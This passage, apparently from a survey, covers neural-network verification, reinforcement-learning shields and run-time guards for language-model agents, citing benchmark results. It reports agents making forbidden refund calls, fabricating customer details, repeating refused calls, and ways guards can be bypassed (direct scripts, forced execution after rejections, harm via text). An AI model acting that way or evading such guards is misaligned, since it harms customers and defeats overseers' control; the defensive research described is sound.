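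In the 2025 results for the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so at least 19 instances received contradictory answers. Both tools kept their points when the organisers checked counterexamples exactly. But when the organisers allowed an error of one millionth, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the incorrect proofs.

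Another benchmark contained 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. CORA reported that it had proved 18 of them and NeuralSAT reported 12, and again only the check with a tolerance exposed these errors. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, though its team had designed the benchmark.

Such a tiny tolerance can matter because computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the sum

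2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer that uses single precision gets 0. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ before subtracting. Double precision keeps more digits and gives 1. The order of the operations matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format. A neural network adds up thousands of terms, and different hardware may add them in a different order. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, which is another way the system model can differ from the real system. Szász and colleagues found that every verifier they tested was unsound for networks as people run them.

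Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examines how much this matters for a much faster kind of check. The check uses the *margin*, which is the gap between the score of the network's chosen label and that of a competing label. A number L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between two inputs. The answer is robust within distance ε if, for every competing label,

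margin > L × ε.

If the margin is 3, L is 8 and ε is 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 2.4, so the label can't change. This check takes milliseconds. However, the same L has to hold for all inputs, so the check fails to certify some robust answers.

That caution is nearly enough to absorb the rounding errors of ordinary networks. Murray tested three image classifiers with a certifier that was itself formally verified. A search for counterexamples found false certificates only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice, and none at the usual values. Murray then altered the networks to make their rounding errors about a million times larger. One of them still labelled 98.33 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, against 98.40 per cent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those approved, Murray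 found a nearby image with a different label. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. There may be more false certificates for both networks, since the search could miss counterexamples.

Murray's remedy requires the margin to exceed L × ε plus a limit on the rounding error anywhere within distance ε. In the example above, the certificate would pass with a rounding limit of 0.01 but not with a limit of 1. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still took only milliseconds per image. It certified slightly fewer images, with a larger loss on CIFAR-10, but a more precise measurement before deployment recovered most of that loss. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. The theory also covers only certain simple networks and excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

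Competition organisers must decide what counts as a counterexample when rounding can change the answer. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, but the output may miss it by up to 0.0001. A tool that submits a counterexample within this tolerance gets full points, but other tools that reported a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the result in a borderline case can still depend on the machine that runs the network.

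### Networks that control machines

A robustness proof covers one decision, but a network that steers a car makes many in a row, and each one changes the inputs to the next. A verifier has to follow the whole set of possible positions and speeds through the network, then through the equations of motion, and back again. Any overestimate of the set carries into the next round. If each round made the set 10 per cent wider than necessary, it would be about 117 times too wide after fifty rounds.

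*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition on such *closed-loop* problems, in which four tools tackled twelve benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car in front starts between 79 and 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down. The tools have to show that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds. The network decides every tenth of a second, so the proof has to cover fifty decisions.

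Another benchmark uses a system related to ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The system consists of nine networks, one for each advisory it might have given a second earlier, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. The proof also has to cover the different accelerations with which a pilot can respond to an advisory.

These networks are tiny and the starting conditions are narrow. In the car example, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. In a third benchmark, a simplified car has to reach a target within ten seconds, and its starting position varies by 0.05 in each direction. The tools also don't always analyse the same system. One of them, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its output continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each output steady until the next decision, so a proof from immrax applies to a slightly different controller.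 Sasaki and colleagues say that current methods still can't handle the very large networks in many real applications.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a verifier can't make the network linear by fixing each unit as active or inactive. The two vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and label about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of the 200 properties, each allowing pixel values to change by just one step out of 255.

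Work on text has also used small models. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues computed robustness bounds for transformers with up to three layers that classified reviews as positive or negative. The bounds covered small changes to the numbers that represent one or two words in a review.

Leading laboratories rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. The fast margin check scales much better, and Murray notes that recent work has applied it to models with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing also works on large classifiers, though its guarantees are statistical. Both methods show that a label stays the same near a given input, which is a much narrower claim than one about how a language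 model behaves in conversation.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, proves a broader kind of statement about very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. It gives lower limits on their accuracy over all possible lists. The simplest proof runs the network on every list. This is feasible with 64 possible numbers and four positions, which give about 16.8 million lists, but not for a language model, because there are far too many possible texts.

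Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the network finds its answer. Its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. A proof can therefore check that larger numbers always receive enough extra weight, without running the network on every list. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and a more accurate account of its workings gave tighter limits.

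The difficulty was that the explanation left out small irregularities in the trained network's weights that serve no clear purpose. A proof has to assume that they all push towards a wrong answer, and these worst-case allowances add up as the calculation proceeds. They could grow far more in a model with dozens of layers, and nobody has an explanation of a frontier model that is complete enough to start from. The approach does offer a strict test of interpretability research, because an explanation that omits something important leads to a weak limit or none at all.

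### Properties that have no formula

Even a verifier fast enough for the largest models would need an input region D and an output condition P. An engineer can specify both for robustness around a given input, limits on a fraud score, or rules for an aircraft's advisories, because each can be written as inequalities on the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

"The agent does not deceive the customer" has no agreed formula of this kind. The message "your refund is on its way" is true if the agent has issued the refund and false if it hasn't, so the text alone doesn't settle the matter. Whether a false message is deceptive also depends on what the agent had reason to believe, and a true message can mislead by leaving something out. The shop can formalise one part of the requirement:

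always (agent reports a refund → once refund).

This rule catches false reports of payment, but an agent could obey it and still talk customers out of refunds they are owed.

Some of the competition's sentence classifiers have to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to disclose this. The benchmark's designers wrote many versions of each question, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 647.

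A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof covers only the box, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. Even if the classifier recognises the question, a different part of the chatbot still has to answer truthfully.

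## Enforcing rules while the system runs

No verifier can prove that a large language model will never call the refund tool too early, but the shop can still stop early refunds from going out. It can place a small program between the model and the tool to check each call against the shop's rules before the tool runs. The program is simple enough to verify, and the check stays the same when the shop replaces the language model.

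Two lines of research develop shields and guards, which enforce rules while a system runs. A *shield* blocks or replaces a learned controller's unsafe actions. Engineers compute it in advance from a model of the system. A *guard* checks each tool call of a language-model agent against formal rules. Most shields and guards apply a yes-or-no rule, whereas ProbGuard acts on an estimated probability of trouble.

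### Shields

*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to get more reward. It often has to try an unsafe action to learn that its reward is low, and even after training, nothing prevents it from taking that action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning so that a safety rule would hold from the first training step.

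One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. These facts make up the system model, which leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. That relationship isn't known in advance, so the controller has to learn it.

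The shield comes from a game between the controller and its surroundings. The controller sets the valve, and the surroundings determine the flows, which are assumed to be as unfavourable as the system model allows. A program computes the *winning region* W, the largest set of safe states in which the controller has at least one action whose possible results all lie in W. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those with no action whose possible results all lie in the remaining set, until there are no more to remove.

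For the tank, one can follow the calculation backwards from an overflow.

1. A level of 100 litres breaks the rule.
2. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is already too much, because 2 litres may flow in and none may flow out.
3. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, 96 litres is too much.
4. Opening the valve at 94 litres may lead to 96 litres with two seconds to go, so the shield forbids it. From 93 litres, the level can reach 99 at most.

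So the shield intervenes well before anything has gone wrong. It also forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve is allowed to open again. The whole game has 602 states.

A *pre-emptive* shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the controller choose first and replaces the choice only if it could lead out of W, so it also works with a finished controller. A controller trained behind a post-posed shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield has always corrected them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. Both types interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead, in some environment that fits the system model, to a violation that no later action could prevent.

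The size of the game depends on the rule and the system model but not on the controller, so computing a shield for a network with a billion weights takes no more work than for one with a hundred. This is a great advantage over proving properties of the network itself. Software has also made shields easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents *TempestPy*, which computes shields inside Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for training controllers.

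### When the system model is wrong

The guarantee holds only as long as the environment behaves as the system model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues count any state in which the environment has violated the model as a win for the controller, so once a burst pipe has visibly broken the model's assumptions, the shield permits every valve setting.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage a wrong assumption does. In their simulated mine, a pump must run after the water rises but stay off after a sensor detects methane, because the pump could ignite the gas. The system model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

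The remedy is to keep the assumptions as explicit formulas and monitor them. When one fails, a learning program weakens it enough to fit what happened. If no shield can enforce the rules under the weaker assumption, the program weakens a rule as well, and another program computes a new shield. In the mine example, the new rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it sometimes failed. A fixed shield with both rules succeeded throughout training but failed every test. The adaptive shield succeeded in both and earned almost the same reward. It replaced 19 per cent of the controller's actions during the tests, compared with 40 per cent for the fixed shield. But a run counted as a success if it satisfied the repaired rules, which allowed the water to stay high for as long as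 the methane lasted.

They repeated the test with Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. Below a certain level, the oxygen ran down twice as fast as in the system model. The fixed shield failed. The adaptive shield kept the oxygen rule in every test but dropped some goals of reaching divers. Two methods that train a controller to respect limits without a shield also kept the submarine supplied. They earned about 20 points each, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield, but with five training runs per method, the gap could be due to chance.

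An automatic repair determines which requirement is dropped. For the mine, giving up the pumping was clearly right, but a company would usually want to make that choice itself before an emergency. An engineer can also allow for error from the start. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a system model that gives a set of possible probabilities for each step, and requires the shield to always have an action it can permit, whichever of these probabilities is correct.

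### Limits on learning a temporal rule

In many environments, a controller can learn to satisfy a temporal formula from experience alone, which is useful because system models are hard to get right. But Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for most formulas, no algorithm can guarantee that the controller will learn this.

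The guarantee is the usual one in learning theory. After N steps of experience, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

Their proof builds on a simple example. Suppose a controller waits in a room with two buttons. With a small probability p, one button opens the exit and the other drops the controller into a pit, and it can never leave either place. Otherwise nothing happens. The formula is "eventually exit". A controller that always presses the right button gets out with certainty, however small p is, and one that always presses the wrong button never does. It can tell the buttons apart only after something has happened, and the probability of that within N presses is

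1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a billion, a million presses give a probability of about 0.001. The controller still has to guess in nearly every case, and it guesses wrong half the time. A larger N doesn't help, because for any N, a small enough p causes the same failure. "Always not in the pit" fails in the same way, so the result applies to safety properties as well as liveness.

If the controller instead has to exit within 100 presses and p is one in a billion, even the right button will almost certainly fail, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Yang and colleagues proved that a formula is learnable exactly when its truth can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. The rule "no unconfirmed refund in the first 100 actions" is therefore learnable, but "no unconfirmed refund ever" is not.

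Extra knowledge about the environment also restores the guarantee. If p is known to be at least 0.001, about 3,000 presses give the controller a 95 per cent chance of learning which button is which. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) covers temporal formulas in general, provided that the algorithm is given a rough estimate of how long a run must be to reveal the long-term behaviour. A shield relies on prior knowledge too, because its system model lists in advance what can happen. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee from experience alone, but it doesn't imply that any particular trained controller will break its rule.

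### Guards for language-model agents

Enforcing the refund rule requires less prediction than enforcing the water tank rule. No money moves until the agent calls the refund tool, so a guard can check the history for an unused confirmation and block the call if there is none. The guard doesn't need a system model of the customer.

*AgentSpec* (2025) is a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The shop could write a rule that runs when the agent calls the refund tool, checks whether the amount exceeds £50 and, if so, asks the user to confirm before the payment goes out. The same language works for agents that run code, control household robots or drive vehicles. It also allows weaker responses, such as having the agent examine its own behaviour, which leaves the decision to the language model.

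AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway, already sold to cloud customers, that checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules written in a language called Cedar. The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. AWS put it outside the agent's code because a language model's plan can't be trusted. A rule in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* permits a refund tool only for users with a refund agent's role and only for amounts below 200. The rule applies to each request separately, so ten refunds of 199 on the same order would all pass.

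### How LeanGuard decides

A guard for the shop's stricter rule has to take the history into account. In *LEANGUARD*, Sreehari Sankar and colleagues describe such a guard, LeanGuard, and prove that it applies its rules correctly. They write the rules in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the guard runs the same definitions that the proofs are about.

When the agent proposes a tool call, LeanGuard holds it back and gathers evidence from the company's database and a journal of earlier calls and their outcomes, neither of which the agent can write to. The agent's statements and text returned by tools don't count as evidence, so the agent can't establish that a customer agreed by saying so. Each confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact action and details the customer saw.

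LeanGuard then applies three kinds of rule:

- A *permit* opens a class of calls. The guard denies any call that no permit covers.
- A *requirement* adds a condition that a permitted call must also meet.
- A *forbid* rules a call out, whatever the other rules allow.

The conditions can use "previously", "once" and "since", the backward-looking operators of temporal logic. An engineer can limit each operator to a time window or to events that concern the same order or customer. The whole decision is

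allow ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every applicable requirement holds ∧ no applicable forbid holds ∧ no check ended in an error.

The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose the shop pays refunds only on orders that are not under investigation for fraud, and the database field that records investigations is blank. A program that treated the blank as "false", meaning no investigation, would pay the refund. LeanGuard instead records an error and denies the call.

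A permit could allow the refund agent to issue refunds on the customer's own orders, and a requirement could be that it gets a fresh confirmation for each refund.

| Proposed call | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £20 | The agent has looked up the order, but the customer hasn't confirmed | Deny, with a hint to ask the customer |
| Refund £200 | The customer has confirmed £20 | Deny, because the amounts differ |
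| Refund £20 | The customer has confirmed £20 | Allow |
| Refund £20 again, because the payment service didn't reply | The first refund has used up the confirmation | Deny |

The second row handles a mismatch between a £20 confirmation and a £200 payment, which the temporal formula alone could not express. The fourth row works because LeanGuard records a call in the journal before the tool runs, without waiting for the payment's result.

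Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, the program's answer agrees with the temporal-logic meaning of the rules. So any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formula above. Lean checks the proofs once, when an engineer builds the policy, so they add no delay while the agent works.

The theorem protects the shop's money only if the evidence matches reality and every call with consequences passes through the guard. If an old script can still reach the payment service directly, an unconfirmed refund can go out without LeanGuard checking it. Accurate evidence is especially hard to ensure for confirmations, because something has to turn a customer's free-form reply into a record, and the proof doesn't cover that step. In the experiments, a separate language-model call stood in for the confirmation screen. An audit found that it sometimes produced wrong records, including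 an approval that left out the customer's limit on a payment.

### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

The first experiment used 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Sankar and colleagues used 45 rules to cover the parts of the benchmark's policies that a guard can enforce. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them. Each model attempted every task three times: without the guard, with a guard that only refused, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and suggested a remedy.

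| Model | Solved without guard | Solved with guard | Solved with guard and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. This count comes from replaying the conversations afterwards, which could not show whether a customer had consented, so the true number is probably higher. With the guard, the agents carried out none. The guard and the count use the same rules, so this result follows from the design, but it confirms that the program worked as intended.

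With the guard that only refused, the agents solved about 53 fewer tasks, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Whether such a guard is still worth using depends on how much harm a forbidden call can do. When the guard also gave feedback, the loss shrank to 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the loss came from retail tasks, where success fell by 7.9 points even with feedback. Success on airline and telecom tasks rose slightly.

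The rules also covered only part of each policy. A language model that judged the conversations against the full English text flagged 9.7 per cent of them without the guard and 6.5 per cent with the guard and feedback. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements that nobody had formalised, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

Agents often responded poorly to refusals. After 30 per cent of refusals without feedback, the agent's next attempt repeated the call, and the guard refused it again. Feedback reduced this to 22 per cent and raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. These figures overstate the problem, because the right response to some refusals is to give up.

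Lean can also search for a correction. If the agent tries to refund an order to the wrong card, the search can substitute the original payment method and prove that the new call satisfies the rules. Different arguments might have solved the problem in 252 of the refusals. The search found a provably acceptable call for 88 of these, including 64 refunds to the original payment method. It typically took 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran it only on recorded conversations, so nobody yet knows whether such corrections would help an agent finish its task.

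Their second experiment used DTap, a benchmark that measures how often attackers can make an agent do something harmful.

| Model | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with guard | Successful direct attacks, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 20.2% → 10.3% | 46.7% → 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.9% → 11.3% | 53.1% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.8% → 11.7% | 71.6% → 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4% → 12.8% | 74.4% → 11.0% |
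| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.9% → 18.1% | 40.3% → 3.7% |
| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

Agents completed fewer legitimate tasks with the guard because the researchers ran it in a *read-only* deployment, in which agents were allowed to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything. The guard therefore refused every booking, trade and email, even those the customer wanted. Agents solved 1,918 legitimate cases without the guard that they failed with it. In 992 of these, the guard first intervened by refusing to register a patient, and in another 810 by refusing some other change.

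Telecom was the exception, because its legitimate tasks rarely change anything. Agents there still completed about 75 per cent of tasks, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. In travel, finance and legal work, no direct attack succeeded, but no agent completed a legitimate task either. The experiment gives good evidence that barring changes stops attacks that need them, but little evidence that LeanGuard can distinguish wanted changes from harmful ones, which the shop needs from a guard on an agent that pays refunds.

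Attackers still succeeded in 289 guarded conversations, counting indirect attacks. The guard let through no calls that changed anything in these conversations. The harm lay in what the agent told the user, which a guard on tool calls doesn't check.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bleaker result on the older τ-bench. Its checker intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks *safely*, meaning that they reached the right result without breaking a rule on the way. The checker also multiplied the amount of text the language models had to process by 2.0 to 2.8, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

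Safe success was rare even without a checker. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B solved 21.2 per cent of tasks without one, none of them safely. With the strictest checker, it solved 21.5 per cent, and 0.6 per cent safely. The smaller GLM-4-9B's safe success rate on airline tasks rose from 0.7 to 4.7 per cent. The checker therefore failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones, but it didn't ruin tasks that would otherwise have gone well.

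One reason is that the checker was the same language model with a different prompt. It read the rules in English and judged each proposal from the text it was given, while LeanGuard consults a database and a journal. The difference matters most for identifiers. GPT-OSS-20B often made up customer details instead of asking for them, and an audit program found made-up data in 93.7 per cent of its retail conversations. A checker that stopped 94 per cent of all such violations could hardly have left so many, so the two figures probably use different definitions of a violation. A language model can easily miss that an order number was made up, but a program can look up whether the number appeared in an earlier tool result, and Sah and colleagues recommend adding this check.

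The designs also treat repeated refusals differently. LeanGuard denies a forbidden call however often the agent proposes it. In the τ-bench study, the system carried out the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, so it could not guarantee that forbidden calls were blocked. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 conversations, and counting those as failures would have changed each success rate by at most 0.3 points.

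The agents' abilities matter more. GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, both small and old by current standards, solved at most 29 per cent of tasks without a checker, while the five Qwen models solved 73 per cent of theirs. A model that rarely completes a task is unlikely to find another way to do it after a rejection. Even this explanation is uncertain, because GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate of zero after safety rejections in retail is based on only three rejections.

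Agents solved about 70 per cent of the tasks under the guard, and all of these count as safe by LeanGuard's rules. But the unguarded agents in that study had already solved nearly as many without a detected violation. The guard can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two studies, and most of it comes from the models, the tasks and the definition of a violation. Dantas and colleagues consider the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their review, but note that it rests on a single study and needs replication.

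Checks can also help an agent complete more tasks. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check a model's reasoning and tool calls as it works, and returns feedback when the model breaks a rule. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer. With these checks, Qwen3-30B completed 87 per cent of τ²-bench's telecom tasks, up from 32 per cent. The tasks involved no simulated customer, and a telecom rulebook largely sets out the steps of a repair, so an agent that obeys it is probably also getting closer to a solution. The refund rule states what the agent must avoid, but not how to help the customer.

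### Safe steps and safe tasks

According to Dantas and colleagues, run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. However, its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches, so a sequence of permitted steps can still lead to a bad outcome.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a larger size. After the customer confirms, the agent cancels the original order and then tries to order the larger jacket. That jacket costs more, so the guard blocks the call until the customer confirms the price difference. If the customer has already left the chat, they end up with no jacket, even though every call that went through obeyed the rules.

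The mistake was to cancel the first order before the second was certain, so a stricter check on the second call would not have helped. The water tank has the same problem when it holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for another second. A shield avoids such states by planning ahead, but for the exchange it would need a system model of the customer, the stock and the payment service, and a customer's behaviour is harder to bound than the flow through a valve. The shop could instead give the agent a single exchange tool that completes both steps or neither.

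Blocking also can't make the agent take a required action. If the shop requires each confirmed refund to go out within five days, it needs a program that responds when the agent misses the deadline, for example by paying the refund itself or alerting staff.

Planning ahead is easier when the system model is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the shop also limits refunds to £1,000 a day. An agent that collects confirmations for £6,000 of refunds in one morning will have to break either the limit or the deadline, even if it makes no further mistake. A guard that checked only payments would detect this too late. A shield would stop the agent from asking for another confirmation once unpaid refunds reached £5,000.

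## Building rules into learned models

A guard acts after a network has produced its output. Engineers can also build a rule into the network itself by changing how it learns, what its last layer can output, or how it turns what it recognises into a decision. Networks that learn from examples alone often break simple rules. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) combines driving videos with 243 logical requirements on which labels a road user can have at the same time. According to *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), at least 89 per cent of existing models' predictions broke at least one of these requirements.

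### A penalty during training

Training lowers a network's *loss*, a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced an extra term for breaking a rule. Suppose the network gives a probability to each of several yes-or-no statements, and let p(c) be the resulting probability of a whole combination of answers c. For a rule K,

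semantic loss = −log Σ p(c),

where the sum runs over every combination c that satisfies K. The sum is the probability that the rule holds.

Suppose the shop has a network that marks refund requests as "approve" or "refuse", and exactly one of the two must be true. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the rule holds with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the semantic loss is 0.82. At 0.95 and 0.05, the rule holds with probability 0.905 and the loss falls to 0.10. Swapping the two numbers would give the same loss, because the penalty depends on the rule and not on the right answer. Training therefore minimises

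ordinary loss + μ × semantic loss,

where the engineer chooses the weight μ. Since the penalty needs no right answers, the network can also learn from unlabelled examples. On three standard image collections, this brought classifiers trained with few labels close to the best results of the time.

Penalizing a network for breaking a rule during training does not guarantee that it will follow the rule at run time. Nothing checks the rule after training, so a network that satisfies it on every training example can still break it on a new one.

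### A layer that enforces the rule

A *constraint layer* comes at the end of a network and moves any output that breaks a rule to one that satisfies it. Suppose a network proposes how much of a £100 order to repay in cash and how much as a voucher, and the two amounts together must not exceed £100. If it proposes £80 and £60, the total is £40 too high. The layer finds the nearest permitted point by taking half the excess from each amount:

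(80, 60) − (20, 20) = (60, 40).

A proposal that already satisfies the rule passes unchanged. The rule holds for every input, whatever the network's weights are, without anyone having to verify the trained network.

Correcting the output is harder when several rules apply at once. If the network proposes £130 in cash and a £10 voucher, taking £20 from each brings the total to £100 but leaves a voucher of minus £10. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computes a correction for every combination of rules, discards the results that still break a rule, and keeps the one closest to the network's proposal. In this example, that is £100 in cash and no voucher. With m rules there are up to 2ᵐ − 1 combinations, so the layer becomes slow when there are many rules.

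These corrections work for linear rules. For nonlinear rules, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approximates the rule with a linear one, corrects the output, and repeats both steps. If the rules meet certain conditions, this brings the violation below any tolerance the engineer chooses, though not necessarily to zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested their layer on a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. They compared it with a network trained with a penalty for violations and averaged the results over five training runs.

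| Network | Constraints violated | Task cost | Computing time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | 2.60% | 438,000 | 43 ms |
| Constraint layer | 0% | 862,000 | 1,563 ms |

The layer roughly doubled the task cost, which adds up the robot's distance from the goal and its steering effort. Part of the increase presumably comes from going round obstacles instead of through them, since collisions don't count towards the cost. When the researchers added the layer only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. A network that trains with the layer can learn to work with its corrections.

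Enforcing a rule doesn't always make a network worse at its task. On a task of learning a curve that had to stay within limits, the average squared error was 0.0045 with the penalty and 0.0020 with the layer, but results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantee covers only the specified rules, and it holds only if some output can satisfy all of them at once.

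### A network that feeds a logic program

A constraint layer suits rules about numbers that the network outputs. The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is about things in a picture, and nobody can write "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. *DeepProbLog*, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2018, divides the work. A neural network recognises the concepts and gives each a probability, and a logic program works out the decision:

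P(stop | image) = Σ P(c | image),

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts c from which "stop" follows. If the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, the three combinations with at least one of them add up to

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

In DeepProbLog, the probability of a decision changes smoothly with the probabilities the network assigns to each concept, so training can work backwards from a wrong decision to the concepts behind it. The training images need only the label "stop" or "go", so nobody has to mark every pedestrian and traffic light. Each added concept doubles the number of possible combinations, but DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact circuit, so it often doesn't have to list every combination.

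Unlike with the semantic loss, the rule still applies at run time, and a decision that contradicts the recognised concepts has zero probability. But the guarantee doesn't cover errors in recognising the concepts. If the network misses a pedestrian, the program will apply the rule correctly and still deduce "go".

### Proposing and checking

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a symbolic checker should control the final output wherever the rules are explicit, checking takes little compute and violations have serious consequences. Their design is a run-time guard backed by a conventional solver. A network proposes a solution and the checker tests it against the rules. If the solution fails, the checker reports the fault, such as two fives in the same row of a Sudoku, and the network tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the solver takes over. Every answer has passed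 either the checker or the solver, so none breaks the rules, however bad the network is.

A network called SATNet solved 98.3 per cent of Sudoku puzzles that resembled its training examples, with 31 to 42 digits filled in, but only 3.2 per cent of harder puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in. A stronger network, AKOrN, solved 89.5 per cent of the harder puzzles after generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each. NeurASP uses a network only to read the digits and leaves the puzzle to a solver. Its solutions always satisfied the rules for the digits it had read.

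Sudoku is a poor example of the design's benefits, however. A conventional solver needs about 42 millionths of a second for the hardest puzzles, while a network needs about a hundredth of a second to propose an answer, so the solver alone would be faster. The design makes more sense where solving is slow. In a delivery-routing problem with 100 stops and time windows, repeated repair reduced the share of invalid routes from 38.22 to 0.03 per cent, though a solver would still have to handle those that remained invalid.

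Kong and colleagues answer four objections.

- *Larger networks will learn the rules.* They reply that GPT-5 solved only 33 per cent of a hard set of Sudoku variants. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so this is weak evidence about current models. Their better reply is that accuracy is an average, and even 99.9 per cent accuracy doesn't tell a user whether the answer in front of them is correct. A checker does.
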